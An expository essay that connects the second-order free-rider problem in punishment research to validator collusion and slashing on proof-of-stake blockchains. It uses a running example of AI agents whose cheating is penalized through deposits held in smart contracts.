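# Validator collusion and the problem of who punishes the punishers

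## Punishment, validators and the question that joins them

The second-order free-rider problem is a puzzle in the theory of cooperation. A group can keep its members honest by punishing those who cheat, but punishers lose time, money or safety. Members who behave well but leave the punishing to others therefore do better than those who punish. Validator collusion is a problem in the design of blockchains, the shared digital records behind currencies such as ether. A blockchain can carry programs that confiscate a cheat's money without anyone having to choose to punish. But those programs take effect only through validators, the participants who keep the record, and validators can agree among themselves to break the blockchain's rules.

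Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. The problems arise together wherever a group stops punishing its own cheats and relies on code to do it. AI agents, programs that act and spend money on someone's behalf, are likely candidates for this because the usual alternative is a lawsuit, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an agent in court.

### Free riders and the people who punish them

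A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists study public goods with the public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides whether to put any into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, ran a version with groups of five, in which a player could put in €0.50 or nothing and the pot was multiplied by 3.1. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but a player who contributes nothing keeps the €0.50 and still collects a share. Free-riders therefore earn more than contributors, and contributions typically collapse over successive rounds.

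A tram line works in much the same way. Fares keep the trams running, and a passenger without a ticket gets to work just as fast as one who paid. The paying passengers could confront the fare-dodger themselves, which would be a form of peer punishment, where individuals punish cheats directly at some loss to themselves. In the laboratory game, a player could spend €0.50 to take €1.00 from someone who had not contributed. On a real tram, the punisher faces an unpleasant argument and possibly a punch, and Traulsen and colleagues remark that commuters hardly ever take this on. Most honest passengers buy their tickets but leave the confrontation to someone else. This makes them second-order free-riders, people who contribute to the public good but not to the punishment of those who don't.

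People who don't punish free riders could be punished too. But Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) explain in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* that this also requires a sacrifice from the punisher, so the temptation to free-ride returns at every further level of punishment. They add that anthropologists surveying small-scale societies found peer punishment of free riders to be very rare.

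Tram companies that hire inspectors are using pool punishment, in which members pay in advance into a fund or institution that does the punishing. A police force is the usual example. Traulsen and colleagues trace the idea of such an authority, set up by consent, to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Peer punishment costs nothing when nobody cheats, but inspectors must be paid either way. In the experiment, players had to decide whether to pay €0.50 towards a "police" before they knew who would contribute to the pot.

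A punishment fund does not eliminate second-order free-riding by itself, since everyone would prefer that somebody else pay for enforcement. In a game where police were the only form of punishment, few players paid for them at first. Most did once the rules changed so that the police also fined people who contributed to the pot but not to the police.

### How validators run a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together so that users don't have to trust a single administrator. Grimmelmann and Windawi (2023), in *Blockchains as Infrastructure and Semicommons*, observe that a sole administrator can discriminate between users, take bribes to alter entries, or lie about the ledger's contents. Dividing the work among many maintainers denies that power to any one of them, but the maintainers then have to agree on what the ledger contains.

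Under proof of stake, participants called validators agree on blocks of transactions by voting. They also propose the blocks, and they earn rewards for this work. Each validator locks up a deposit, called its stake, to take part, and its vote is weighted by the size of that stake. Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, has worked this way since 2022, and its guide *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* describes the process. A validator deposits 32 ether. Every twelve seconds, the protocol randomly picks one validator to gather pending transactions into a block. The others re-run those transactions to check the results, and a randomly chosen committee votes on the block. Each active validator votes once in every 32 of these turns.

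A block becomes final once validators holding at least two-thirds of all the stake have voted for it in two rounds. After that, nobody can reverse it without a great deal of stake being destroyed. The share of votes required for finality is called the quorum.

Validators who fail to vote miss their reward. Slashing is a far harsher penalty, in which a validator is expelled and its stake confiscated on proof that it broke the rules. A technical handbook, eth2book.info's *Part 2*, lists only two kinds of offence that trigger slashing on Ethereum: proposing two different blocks for the same place in the chain, and voting in ways that break the rules on checkpoints, the blocks that mark progress towards finality. Validators sign their blocks and votes, so the signed messages can be used to prove the offence. Ethereum's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that if votes could earn rewards but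 never lose money, a validator would be equally happy to vote for several competing versions of the ledger at once. A validator slashed alone loses about 1 per cent of its stake, while one slashed together with a large part of the network can lose all of it.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it when stated conditions are met. *The Agent Economy* gives the example of one agent hiring another to do a computation. The hiring agent pays into the contract, the other submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract verifies the proof and releases the money. A contract can also take money away when stated conditions are met, and penalties written into software in this way are called programmable enforcement.

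### Ten agents and a hundred validators

Suppose ten AI agents share a service, such as a dataset that they all use and have all promised to help keep accurate. Each agent locks a deposit of 100 in a smart contract, which confiscates the deposit if it receives proof that the agent has cheated. The contract runs on a blockchain with 100 validators, none of which are among the ten agents. The validators have equal stakes, so each has one vote. A block needs a two-thirds quorum, or 67 votes, to become final.

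This is a simplified version of systems people are already building. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) describe how the components developed in *Tempting the Agent*. The payment protocol x402, launched in May 2025, lets software buy data or computing power over the web. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard from August 2025, sets up public registers of agents and their reputations. Under ERC-8183, which followed in February 2026, a contract holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. Gatta and colleagues also model a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats. They argue that reputation alone may not deter cheating when an agent can abandon an identity with a bad reputation and cheaply return under a new one.

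The details of such deposits are still open. The contract code of *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, requires each agent to lock a sum for each task and splits any confiscated money equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) leaves penalties to whichever protocol an application adopts.

Several of these works also use the terms "staking" and "slashing" for agents, so it is easy to confuse two sums of money. The contract holds the agent's deposit of 100 as security for the agent's conduct, while the blockchain protocol holds the validator's stake as security for the validator's conduct.

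If the seventh agent cheats and someone sends the proof to the contract, the agent does not lose its deposit of 100 immediately. A validator first has to put the transaction containing the proof into a block, and other validators have to re-run the transaction and vote for the block until 67 votes accumulate. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) includes this condition in its formal model of slashing. Software can compute a penalty at any time, but the penalty takes effect only when its transaction executes in a finalized block. The model is about validators' stakes, but the condition extends easily to an agent's deposit, because a contract on the same chain depends on the same blocks.

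So the agents have mostly escaped the passengers' predicament. Once the proof is in, none of the other nine has to confront the seventh agent, and none can gain by leaving the confrontation to the rest. The hundred validators are now roughly in the position of the tram inspectors. That comparison is an inference, because the experiments on pool punishment concerned people paying for a police force, while the work on slashing starts from computer science. *The Agent Economy* holds that the agents need not trust one another, only the contract's code and the blockchain that executes it. But a blockchain executes nothing unless validators do their work. As Grimmelmann and Windawi put it, "Blockchain governance looks automated, but it is not." The agents no longer need to punish one another, but who makes sure that the validators carry out the punishment?

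The question is at least as old as the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards in a satire about a husband who locks up his wife and posts men at the door. Juvenal adds that the wife is clever and begins her affairs with the guards.

Three fields have worked on modern forms of the question of who punishes the punishers. Biologists developed evolutionary game theory, the study of which behaviour spreads when individuals copy whoever is doing well, and much of the theory of peer and pool punishment comes from it. Economists contributed laboratory games and the habit of asking who gains from breaking a rule. Researchers in distributed computing study how a network of machines can agree on one record even when some of them are broken or send false information. The classical limit is that fewer than a third of the machines may be faulty.

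Zhang and Tian (2022), in *On Blockchain We Cooperate*, are unusual in using all three. Their validators compare what honest and dishonest conduct earned in earlier rounds and imitate whichever earned more. The population settles into general honesty, general dishonesty or a stable mixture, depending on where it starts. Zhang and Tian also cite Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, the economists whose experiments made costly punishment a standard subject.

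### Not checking, taking bribes, forming a cartel

Validators can fail the agents without any ill will. Checking a block takes computing effort and almost every block is valid, so a validator can skip the check, vote yes and collect the reward. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) models a population of honest, self-interested and malicious validators. When nearly all the others are honest, endorsing blocks without checking them pays better than checking them. A fine for endorsing an invalid block does not fully solve this, because honest proposers produce so few invalid blocks that the fine rarely applies.

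A validator is much like the passenger at the window, except that the validator is paid to look. In the example, the danger is that a block gets its 67 votes even though it takes an honest agent's deposit on a worthless proof or returns the seventh agent's deposit.

The seventh agent has a reason to bribe validators, because it is about to lose 100 and would pay somewhat less to keep it. Grimmelmann and Windawi say people turned to distributed ledgers because they feared this kind of corruption in the keeper of a central ledger. A hundred validators are harder to bribe than one administrator. The briber needs many of them, because a single validator who leaves the penalty out of a block only delays it until another validator proposes the next block. But the briber can also use the technology that protects the agents. Chung and Liu-Zhang list earlier studies of bribery through smart contracts,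 including contracts that pay participants only if the attack succeeds.

A cartel needs no outside money, because its members expect to share the proceeds of departing from the protocol together. Grimmelmann and Windawi describe how this works on Bitcoin, where computing power takes the place of stake. A group with more than half of the power can ignore all blocks but its own, keep every reward, and refuse to record other people's transactions. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group on Ethereum needs 51 per cent of the stake to control the contents of future blocks and over 66 per cent to rewrite history. In the example, these thresholds are 51 and 67 validators.

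Validators collude when they deviate together for shared gain, whether or not someone bribes them to do it. A validator who only fails to check is not colluding, which is one reason the two problems have different remedies.

The validators who penalize the seventh agent for cheating are a separate group with no deposit in the contract. But when a cartel of validators breaks the rules, the transaction that would slash its members has to pass through blocks that they propose and finalize. Chung and Liu-Zhang write that here "the enforcer is the defendant." They suggest that the only effective recourse against a large enough cartel may lie outside the protocol, with a court or with a community that agrees to continue from a different version of the ledger.

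## Why those who punish lose out to those who do not

### What each player earns

Suppose five people play the public goods game. Each puts 1 or nothing into the pot, the pot triples, and all five share it equally. Game theorists call a player who puts in nothing a defector. After the payout, any contributor can punish by paying 0.7 for each defector in the group, and each defector loses 0.7 for each punisher.

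If one player defects, the other four put in 1 each, the pot grows from 4 to 12, and all five players collect 2.4. Suppose three of the contributors punish the defector and the fourth does not. The defector loses 0.7 three times and ends with 0.3. Each punisher has paid 1 into the pot and 0.7 to impose the fine, which leaves 0.7, while the fourth contributor has paid only the 1 and keeps 1.4.

The same sums work for any mixture of players. With k contributors, p punishers among them, and d defectors:

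- a defector earns 3k/5 − 0.7p
- a contributor who does not punish earns 3k/5 − 1
- a punisher earns 3k/5 − 1 − 0.7d

The last two lines differ only by 0.7d. A punisher therefore earns less than the second-order free-rider whenever the group contains a defector, and the same otherwise.

In evolutionary models, players tend to copy whoever earns more, so punishers gradually switch to contributing without punishing. With one defector in the group, the payoffs change as follows.

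| Punishers | Contributors who do not punish | Defector earns | Each punisher earns | Each other contributor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.4 | – | 1.4 |

With three punishers, defecting is still the worst choice. With two, the defector gets 1.0, which is more than the punishers earn but less than the other contributors do. With only one, the defector earns more than anyone else and defection starts to spread. A second defector reduces everyone's share of the pot to 1.8 and leaves the last punisher with −0.6. If all five defect, they earn nothing, whereas they would have earned 2 each if all had contributed.

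For players who calculate instead of copying, defecting saves the contribution of 1 but loses 0.6, the defector's own share of the tripled contribution, for a net gain of 0.4. The threat of a single 0.7 fine would be enough to deter them. But in a game played only once, nobody has a selfish reason to carry out the threat, because the defection has already happened.

Removing the defectors doesn't make punishment secure either. When all five players contribute, punishers and non-punishers both earn 2 and nobody can tell them apart. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) point out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* that the number of non-punishers can then grow by chance until defectors can return without much risk. The stakes and fines above come from their model, but they divide each contribution among the other players only. In the first case, that changes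 the payoffs to 0.9 for the defector, 0.55 for a punisher and 1.25 for the other contributor, so the punisher still earns 0.7 less than the other contributor.

### People who punish at a loss

Yet people do punish, even when they can't expect to get their money back. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round. Every unit a student put into the pot returned 0.4 to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained. The students played six rounds in which they could punish and six in which they couldn't. Punishing cost 1 unit and took 3 from the target.

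Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two students met twice. A punished free-rider might contribute more afterwards, but the benefit would go to other students and not to the punisher. Even so, 84.3 per cent of the students punished at least once. Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the likely motive, since students said that free-riders would make them angry. Contributions rose over the rounds when students could punish and fell when they could not.

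Paying 1 to fine someone 3 is a much better bargain than paying 0.7 to fine them 0.7, and the price of punishing seems to matter. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, successive generations of players played in groups of ten. Contributions stayed relatively high when punishing cost 1 or 2 cents, but had fallen to a low level after nine generations when it cost 5 cents. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* notes that outside the laboratory, punishers can also lose the friendship of the people they punish.

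Anger can explain why a student pays to punish a stranger, but not how a habit of punishing lasts in a population where punishers earn less than their neighbours.

### How punishers could hold their ground

The obvious remedy is to punish the non-punishers as well. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) analyzes this remedy using "moralistic" players, who punish anyone who breaks the rule. The rule includes a duty to punish, so someone who lets a defector off has broken it too.

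This works only if being punished lowers a player's payoff more than obeying and punishing does. Suppose that in the group of five one player defects by mistake and another refuses to punish. The refuser saves 0.7 but loses 2.1, because the three remaining players each take 0.7 from the refuser, so refusing is no longer profitable.

The words "or anything else" in the title are a serious qualification, because punishment can enforce an act whether it helps the group, harms it or does nothing. If a rule requires each member to burn 1 instead of putting it into the pot, a member who disobeys keeps the 1 but loses 2.8 through punishment by the four others, and so is better off burning the money. Punishment of this kind can explain why a norm persists, but not why a group has a good norm instead of a bad one.

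People also seem reluctant to punish non-punishers. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, doubt that anyone punishes those who fail to punish non-punishers, and write that the endless recursion "seems like a mathematical trick." When Traulsen and colleagues added fines for non-punishers to a game with peer punishment only, neither contributions nor earnings changed significantly. Their players saw few defectors, so they had few chances to learn who would refuse to punish one.

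Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, argue that punishers' disadvantage shrinks as defectors become rare. An unpunished defector's payoff is 1 higher than a contributor's whether defectors are common or rare, but a punisher falls behind contributors who do not punish by 0.7 for each defector. If only one group in a hundred contains a defector, punishers are on average 0.007 behind.

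A weak force in favour of punishing could outweigh a cost this small, and Boyd and colleagues identify one, competition between groups. In their simulations, groups occasionally fight, the group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and the winners replace the losers. In large groups this pressure is too weak to sustain contributions on its own, but it can sustain punishment, which then sustains contributions. The argument requires groups to compete often enough, and to mix little enough that they remain different from one another. The cost of punishing must also shrink as defectors disappear, which isn't true of the wages of a standing police force.

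Some researchers think competition between groups isn't needed to explain punishment. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) let punishers ignore some offences and let punished free-riders start contributing. Punishers then lose less, and they benefit from the contributions of reformed free-riders who are still in their group. Fehr and Gächter removed that benefit by reshuffling their students, so it can't explain the punishment they observed unless people bring habits into the laboratory that usually benefit them elsewhere.

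Henrich and Boyd rely on conformity instead. In their model, people copy successful individuals but also tend somewhat to copy the majority. If nearly everyone contributes and punishes, conformity favours punishing, while copying the successful favours not punishing. The second effect is weaker because punishment is rarely needed, so those who don't punish earn only slightly more. Occasions to punish someone for failing to punish are rarer still, since one person has to defect by mistake and another has to overlook it by mistake.

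When the fine costs the punisher as much as the target, the weight on conformity needed to stabilize the first level of punishment is about e, the chance that a person who means to cooperate or punish fails to. Each further level multiplies that weight by N × e, where N is the size of the group. In a group of five with an error rate of 5 per cent, the weight needed is about 5 per cent for punishing defectors, 1.25 per cent for punishing non-punishers, and 0.3 per cent for the level above. Without punishment, conformity would need a weight of more than 50 per cent to sustain contributions.

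Even very weak conformity is therefore enough to stabilize punishment at some level, which in turn stabilizes the levels below it. People punish to avoid being punished themselves, and at the lowest level they contribute for the same reason. This works only if the error rate is below 1/N, or under 1 per cent in a group of 100, because otherwise the occasions for punishing don't become rarer at each level. Conformity also stabilizes whatever behaviour is already common, even if that means nobody contributes or punishes. Henrich and Boyd use competition between groups to explain why the cooperative outcome should spread.

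Punishers lose less when they punish by withholding help. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models a group in which people who contribute to a public good earn a good reputation, and members later help only neighbours whose reputation is good. A member who refuses to help a defector keeps the resources that helping would have used, so the punisher ends up better off.

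Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute and accept help but never give any. Fowler showed that in a simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down once such people enter the population. But if refusing to help a deserving neighbour also damages a person's reputation, those who never help will soon stop receiving help. The group must then track who refused whom and whether the refusal was justified, which is a lot to know about every member of a large group.

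Punishers can also share the burden by punishing only when enough others will join them, as in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*.

### Paying the punisher in advance

Pool punishment makes non-punishers easy to spot because players pay for punishment before the game. Suppose each of five players can pay 0.7 into a punishment fund, which then fines each offender 0.7 for every player who paid. If all five contribute to the pot and pay into the fund, each earns 1.3. A player who contributes to the pot but doesn't pay into the fund earns 2.0 if the fund fines only defectors. If it also fines non-payers, the other four players' payments make the fine 2.8, and the player ends with −0.8.

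The fund can do this even if nobody has defected, because its accounts show who hasn't paid. Peer punishment leaves no such record when everyone contributes. But when nobody defects, members of the fund earn only 1.3 each, against 2 under peer punishment. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

In an evolutionary model of the trade, players could also stay out of the game for a safe payoff of 1. When the fund fined only defectors, the population cycled. In the long run, contributors who paid nothing to the fund, defectors, and people who stayed out each dominated two-sevenths of the time, while people who paid into the fund dominated one-seventh. When the fund also fined non-payers, those who paid took over permanently.

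Both results depend on the freedom to stay out. Defectors surrounded by defectors earn 0, so they copy the people who stay out and earn 1. Once most players are out, the remaining groups are small, and a few contributors who happen to meet do well enough for others to copy them. Punishers then have another chance to establish themselves. This only works if a player who stays out earns more than under universal defection but less than the 1.3 that everyone earns with a working fund. When participation was compulsory, defectors took over even when the fund fined non-payers.

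Peer punishers also did well when players could stay out of the game. The supplement by Sigmund and colleagues reports that they dominated 94 per cent of the time in a population of 92. Once the defectors were gone, non-punishers had no advantage over punishers and could replace them only by chance, which takes a long time. When both kinds of punishment were available, peer punishers won unless the fund fined people who did not pay into it, in which case those who paid won.

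Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, tested whether a fund for punishing offenders could stay solvent. Players in the model sat on a grid and interacted with their neighbours, and Perc compared what the fund collected with what it had to spend on punishing offenders across the whole population. Under favourable conditions, the fund stayed solvent with up to half the population defecting, but not if even a small number of players contributed to the public good without paying into the fund.

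The fine on a second-order free-rider has to exceed the payment that the free-rider avoids. Each payer gave the fund 1, and in one set of simulations non-payers faced half the fine that defectors did. When the full fine was 1.99, a non-payer lost 0.995, slightly less than the payment, and non-payers eliminated the payers. When it was 2.01, a non-payer lost 1.005 and the payers won.

Ozono and colleagues found a similar priority in experiments with people. When a fund had too little money to punish everyone, cooperation depended on fining non-payers before defectors, but the order made no difference when the fund had plenty of money.

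The rule that a fund must fine non-payers has an exception. In *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014), players learn whether a fund exists before they decide whether to contribute, and a single payer is enough to set one up. Many players become opportunists, who pay no tax and contribute only if a fund would otherwise punish them. A lone payer in a group of opportunists can therefore make everyone contribute, which is worth more to that player than the tax. In the paper's worked example, about 77 per cent of players are opportunists, but about 73 per cent of groups of five still have a fund. In the other groups nobody is willing to pay the tax, so nobody contributes.

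### Neighbours or police in the laboratory

*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2013) tested these predictions on 238 first-year students in Vienna. The students played 50 rounds in 18 communities of 12 to 14 people. Before each round, every student chose a game with no punishment, a game with peer punishment, a game with a punishment fund, or a small fixed payment for staying out. A contribution of 1 was tripled and shared among the other players in the same game. A peer punisher paid 0.5 to take 1 from each defector, and joining the fund cost 0.5.

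In nine communities the fund fined only defectors, and none of them settled on the game with the fund. In the other nine the fund also fined non-payers, and six communities settled on that game. About a third of students in both conditions chose it at first. By the last round the share had risen to 63 per cent where the fund fined non-payers and fallen to 19 per cent where it didn't. Students contributed in 88.2 per cent of decisions when the fund fined non-payers and 48.9 per cent when it didn't.

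In the experiment's communities where the fund fined non-payers, some students still chose the game with peer punishment, but they punished in only 9 per cent of their decisions. Those who punished earned an average of 3.78 per round, while second-order free-riders, who contributed but left the punishing to others, earned 4.77. Students who paid into the fund earned 4.49, slightly less than the free-riders but much more than the peer punishers.

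Peer punishment lasted longer than the theory predicted. Three communities in each condition settled on it. In the condition where the fund fined non-payers, the small minority of punishers held free-riding in the peer-punishment game to 16 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the design may have helped, since punished students could not retaliate.

Traulsen and colleagues let players use both kinds of punishment in the same game. When players who did not pay for the police were also fined, a majority of the group paid for the police in an average of 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, across eight groups of five. No group had a majority using peer punishment in any of those rounds. But in groups where the police were the only punishment available, fining non-payers cut average earnings by about a third, even though more people contributed.

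### Moving away or voting

Fines on non-payers may be what makes a punishment fund last. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, tested whether people who are reluctant to impose those fines themselves would choose an authority that does. Their participants were 125 biology students in Kiel, who played in 25 groups of five with the same contribution and multiplier that Traulsen and colleagues had used.

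This time the taxpayers shared the cost of the authority. Under the rule that also fined tax evaders, a lone taxpayer paid €0.55, while five taxpayers paid €0.15 each. One taxpayer was enough to set up the authority, which fined offenders €1.00 for each offence. The students first tried both rules, and when the authority fined evaders as well as defectors, contributions rose from 61.4 to 96.5 per cent and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86 a round. The lower cost of the authority probably explains why these fines raised earnings here but lowered them in the earlier experiment, where every supporter of the police paid €0.50.

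The students then played 15 more rounds under a rule of their choice. In ten groups, each student could switch between the two rules every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. The other fifteen groups each held one secret ballot, and the majority's choice bound everyone for all 15 rounds.

Among students who could move, only 35.6 per cent of choices were for the authority that fined evaders. Under majority vote, 12 of the 15 groups chose it, so 80 per cent of students lived under it. Average earnings were €0.64 with free movement and €0.86 with voting. In questionnaires, students who could move said they had hoped everyone would eventually play fair and make an authority unnecessary, but none of their groups played fair for all 15 rounds.

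Hilbe and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. A vote that binds for 15 rounds may have made students think further ahead, and a vote that binds everyone lets each person accept a restriction in return for the same restriction on the others. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so its results don't show which mattered more. Time may also matter, since support for fining evaders among the students who could move rose from 19.6 per cent in the first five rounds to 54.8 per cent in the last five. The Viennese students, who could also move, had 50 rounds to learn.

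### What the inspector earns

Pool punishment can therefore sustain cooperation among people who would rather not punish anyone, provided that the fund also fines those who don't pay into it. But in all of these models and experiments, the fund punishes as intended once someone has paid. Players can gain by breaking the rules, while the inspector has no payoff and so no reason to skip work, ignore fare-dodgers or keep their money.

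The researchers made this simplification knowingly. Sigmund and colleagues list "who guards the guardians" among the questions their model leaves out. Zhang and colleagues excluded corrupt authorities, which they say threaten punishing institutions just as retaliation threatens peer punishment. In their experiment, students paid 0.5 into a fund, and the rules guaranteed the fine. A fund run by people would also have to give them enough reason to collect the fine, even when an offender offers them a bribe not to.

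## Which costs of punishment code removes and which it leaves

When a smart contract imposes a fine, nobody has to confront the offender. But someone still has to notice the offence, assemble the proof and submit it, and validators have to record it in a finalized block before any money moves. Ethereum's penalties for its own validators go through the same stages, and its developers have documented the costs and rewards of most of these stages.

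### From the offence to the fine

To catch a validator that votes for two conflicting blocks, someone has to run a program called a slasher, which records every validator's proposals and votes and checks new ones against the old. Offchain Labs' *Run a slasher*, a guide to one version of Ethereum's software, warns that these records quickly grow to a terabyte or more and advises home validators not to keep them. Sigma Prime's *Running a Slasher*, a guide to a competing version, calls for 256 GB of extra storage and recommends the program only to experts.

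Running a slasher is optional, and nobody pays for it directly. Offchain Labs calls it "an altruistic action" that is not meant to be profitable. If nobody ran one, double votes would go unnoticed and none of the later stages could begin. But a single honest slasher can protect the entire network, because it broadcasts whatever it finds. eth2book.info reports that there seem to be enough volunteers so far.

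Ethereum's slashers look only for offences by validators, so they would not catch the seventh agent corrupting the shared dataset. The other nine agents would have to check its entries themselves or hire somebody to do it. If a check costs 2 and protects all nine, each agent would rather another did it. The second-order free-rider problem therefore remains at the first stage.

A double vote is easy to prove once a slasher has found it, because the validator signed both votes, but a false entry in a dataset leaves no such proof. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that smart contracts that depend on outside information are useless without a reliable digital connection to its source. The ten agents would have to define cheating as something a program can check, such as signing two versions of the same entry, or else appoint a judge, whom someone would also have to monitor.

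The proof then has to reach a validator. *Slasher* (Buterin, 2014), a design from before Ethereum launched, would have paid people to submit it. Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, was writing about currencies in which participants could support two versions of the ledger at once for free. He called this "a classic public goods problem", because no small participant's honesty made much difference to the outcome. Under his proposal, anyone could publish two conflicting signatures by the same participant. The offender would lose the reward for signing, and the informer would receive 33 per cent of it.

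Ethereum as built pays the informer nothing. eth2book's *Part 3*, an annotated edition of the technical specification, explains that reports are too easy to steal. The informer has to show the report to the validator proposing the next block, who can submit it as their own, so the proposer gets the whole reward. Someone who runs both a slasher and a validator can collect the reward by turning off the broadcast and saving the evidence for a block they propose, but that delays the penalty.

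Grimmelmann and Windawi describe how the people who assemble blocks already capture money from transactions that users meant to profit from themselves. These block assemblers could capture a bounty in the agents' contract in the same way.

Including the report is the easiest and best-paid job. Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification of a recent upgrade, sets the proposer's reward at 1/4096 of the offender's stake, or about 0.0078 ether for a stake of 32. Under the formula for ordinary voting rewards in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Validator Strategies in Ethereum 2.0* (Chen and Golab, 2024), a perfect voter earns about 0.000014 ether every 6.4 minutes when 500,000 validators stake 32 ether each. Including one report therefore earns the proposer about as much as two and a half days of voting.

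If a proposer leaves the report out, the next proposer can include it twelve seconds later and collect the reward. But a validator that has left the network can be penalized only until its stake becomes withdrawable. A proposer who includes a penalty against the seventh agent would earn only an ordinary transaction fee unless the contract offered more, regardless of the deposit's size.

The other validators then vote on the block. They earn their usual small rewards and pay a fine if they miss the most important parts of the vote. If 34 of the 100 validators in the example don't vote, the remaining 66 are one short of a quorum and the penalty doesn't become final. When Ethereum falls short of a quorum for four voting rounds in a row, an "inactivity leak" begins. Voters stop earning rewards and absent validators steadily lose stake until blocks become final again.

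Confiscation needs no further decision because every computer that follows the blockchain subtracts the same amount. On Ethereum, the offender first loses 1/4096 of its stake, the same amount that the proposer gains. It then pays for missed votes over about 36 days. Halfway through, it may face a second penalty, which grows with the amount of other stake slashed around the same time. Ethereum destroys the money apart from the proposer's reward, so nobody else profits from a conviction.

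Before the first stage, somebody also has to write and test the code. Grimmelmann and Windawi note that blockchain software is itself a public good, so everyone would prefer someone else to do the work.

### How likely the fine has to be

Suppose the seventh agent would gain 20 by cheating and keep it even if caught. Its expected loss is its deposit of 100 times p, the probability of losing it. Cheating doesn't pay if

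100 × p > 20, or p > 0.2.

The agent loses its deposit only if someone detects the offence, someone reports it, and validators include the report in a block that becomes final. So

p = chance of detection × chance of a report once detected × chance of inclusion once reported.

If these chances are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95, p is about 0.53 and the agent expects to lose 53. If the other agents check less often and the chance of detection falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the expected loss drops to 19.95 and cheating just becomes profitable.

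If validators never include the report, p is zero no matter how closely the other agents watch. A deposit of 1,000 would deter no better than one of 100, because the agent would lose neither. When inclusion is possible but unlikely, a larger deposit can help. If p is 0.05, for example, the deposit would have to exceed 400.

Economists have long studied this trade-off between the size of a penalty and the chance of suffering it. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, connect slashing to that literature, including Gary Becker's work on crime and punishment. They also point out that a network cannot reduce a stake below zero. An agent that has locked 100 can lose only 100, even if the contract sets a larger fine.

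Gatta and colleagues tie an agent's stake to how much business it handles, so its possible loss grows with its opportunities to cheat. An agent caught cheating may also lose future customers. If those customers are worth another 60, p needs to exceed only 20/160, or 0.125. An agent that can easily return under a new name avoids that part of the loss.

Punishment also has to reach the offender. In *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, Bodnar and Salathé (2012) modelled players who share a resource but can punish only those near them. They multiply the fine by the chance that two players are within reach of each other, much as p multiplies the deposit here. Paying into a punishment fund costs the same however short the fund's reach. Someone who damages the agents' dataset without having joined the contract has no deposit to lose.

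Honest agents can lose deposits too. Offchain Labs warns that a badly configured validator can commit a slashable offence by accident. If an honest agent has a probability q of losing its deposit anyway, the condition becomes

100 × (p − q) > 20.

With q at 0.05, p has to exceed 0.25.

All of this assumes that the agent considers what it could lose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that people can communicate threats to agents built on language models, but it is unclear how reliably those agents will respond.

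### The case that code dissolves the puzzle

Alston and colleagues compare blockchains with firms. A manager can watch employees and decide afterwards whom to reward or dismiss, but a network without a manager has no one to do this. If no participant has the authority to punish, they argue, the only option is to commit in advance to penalties that execute automatically. The Ethereum Foundation funded their work. Their argument also applies quite well to the second-order free-rider problem, although they make the comparison with firms rather than with the public goods game.

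The ten agents lock their deposits before anyone cheats, so the threat doesn't depend on anyone deciding afterwards that punishing the seventh is worth the trouble. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly points out that two agents can build trust if one commits to a payment in a smart contract and the other verifies the contract before relying on it.

An agent must lock a deposit before joining the service, much as players paid into the punishment fund before the game. But a deposit is cheaper than a payment into a fund, because honest agents get it back. An honest agent that could have earned 5 per cent a year on its deposit of 100 loses only 5 a year, plus transaction fees.

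The enforcers don't have to be altruists either. Chen and Golab model the validator proposing a block and the validators voting on it as players who calculate their expected earnings. They prove that cooperating with the protocol is an equilibrium, meaning that no validator gains by deviating alone. Cooperating is also a validator's best strategy whatever it expects the others to do. The blockchain and its users as a whole fund the rewards, so the ten agents pay only a small part. No agent has to pay the 0.7 per defector that left punishers with less than free-riders in the public goods game.

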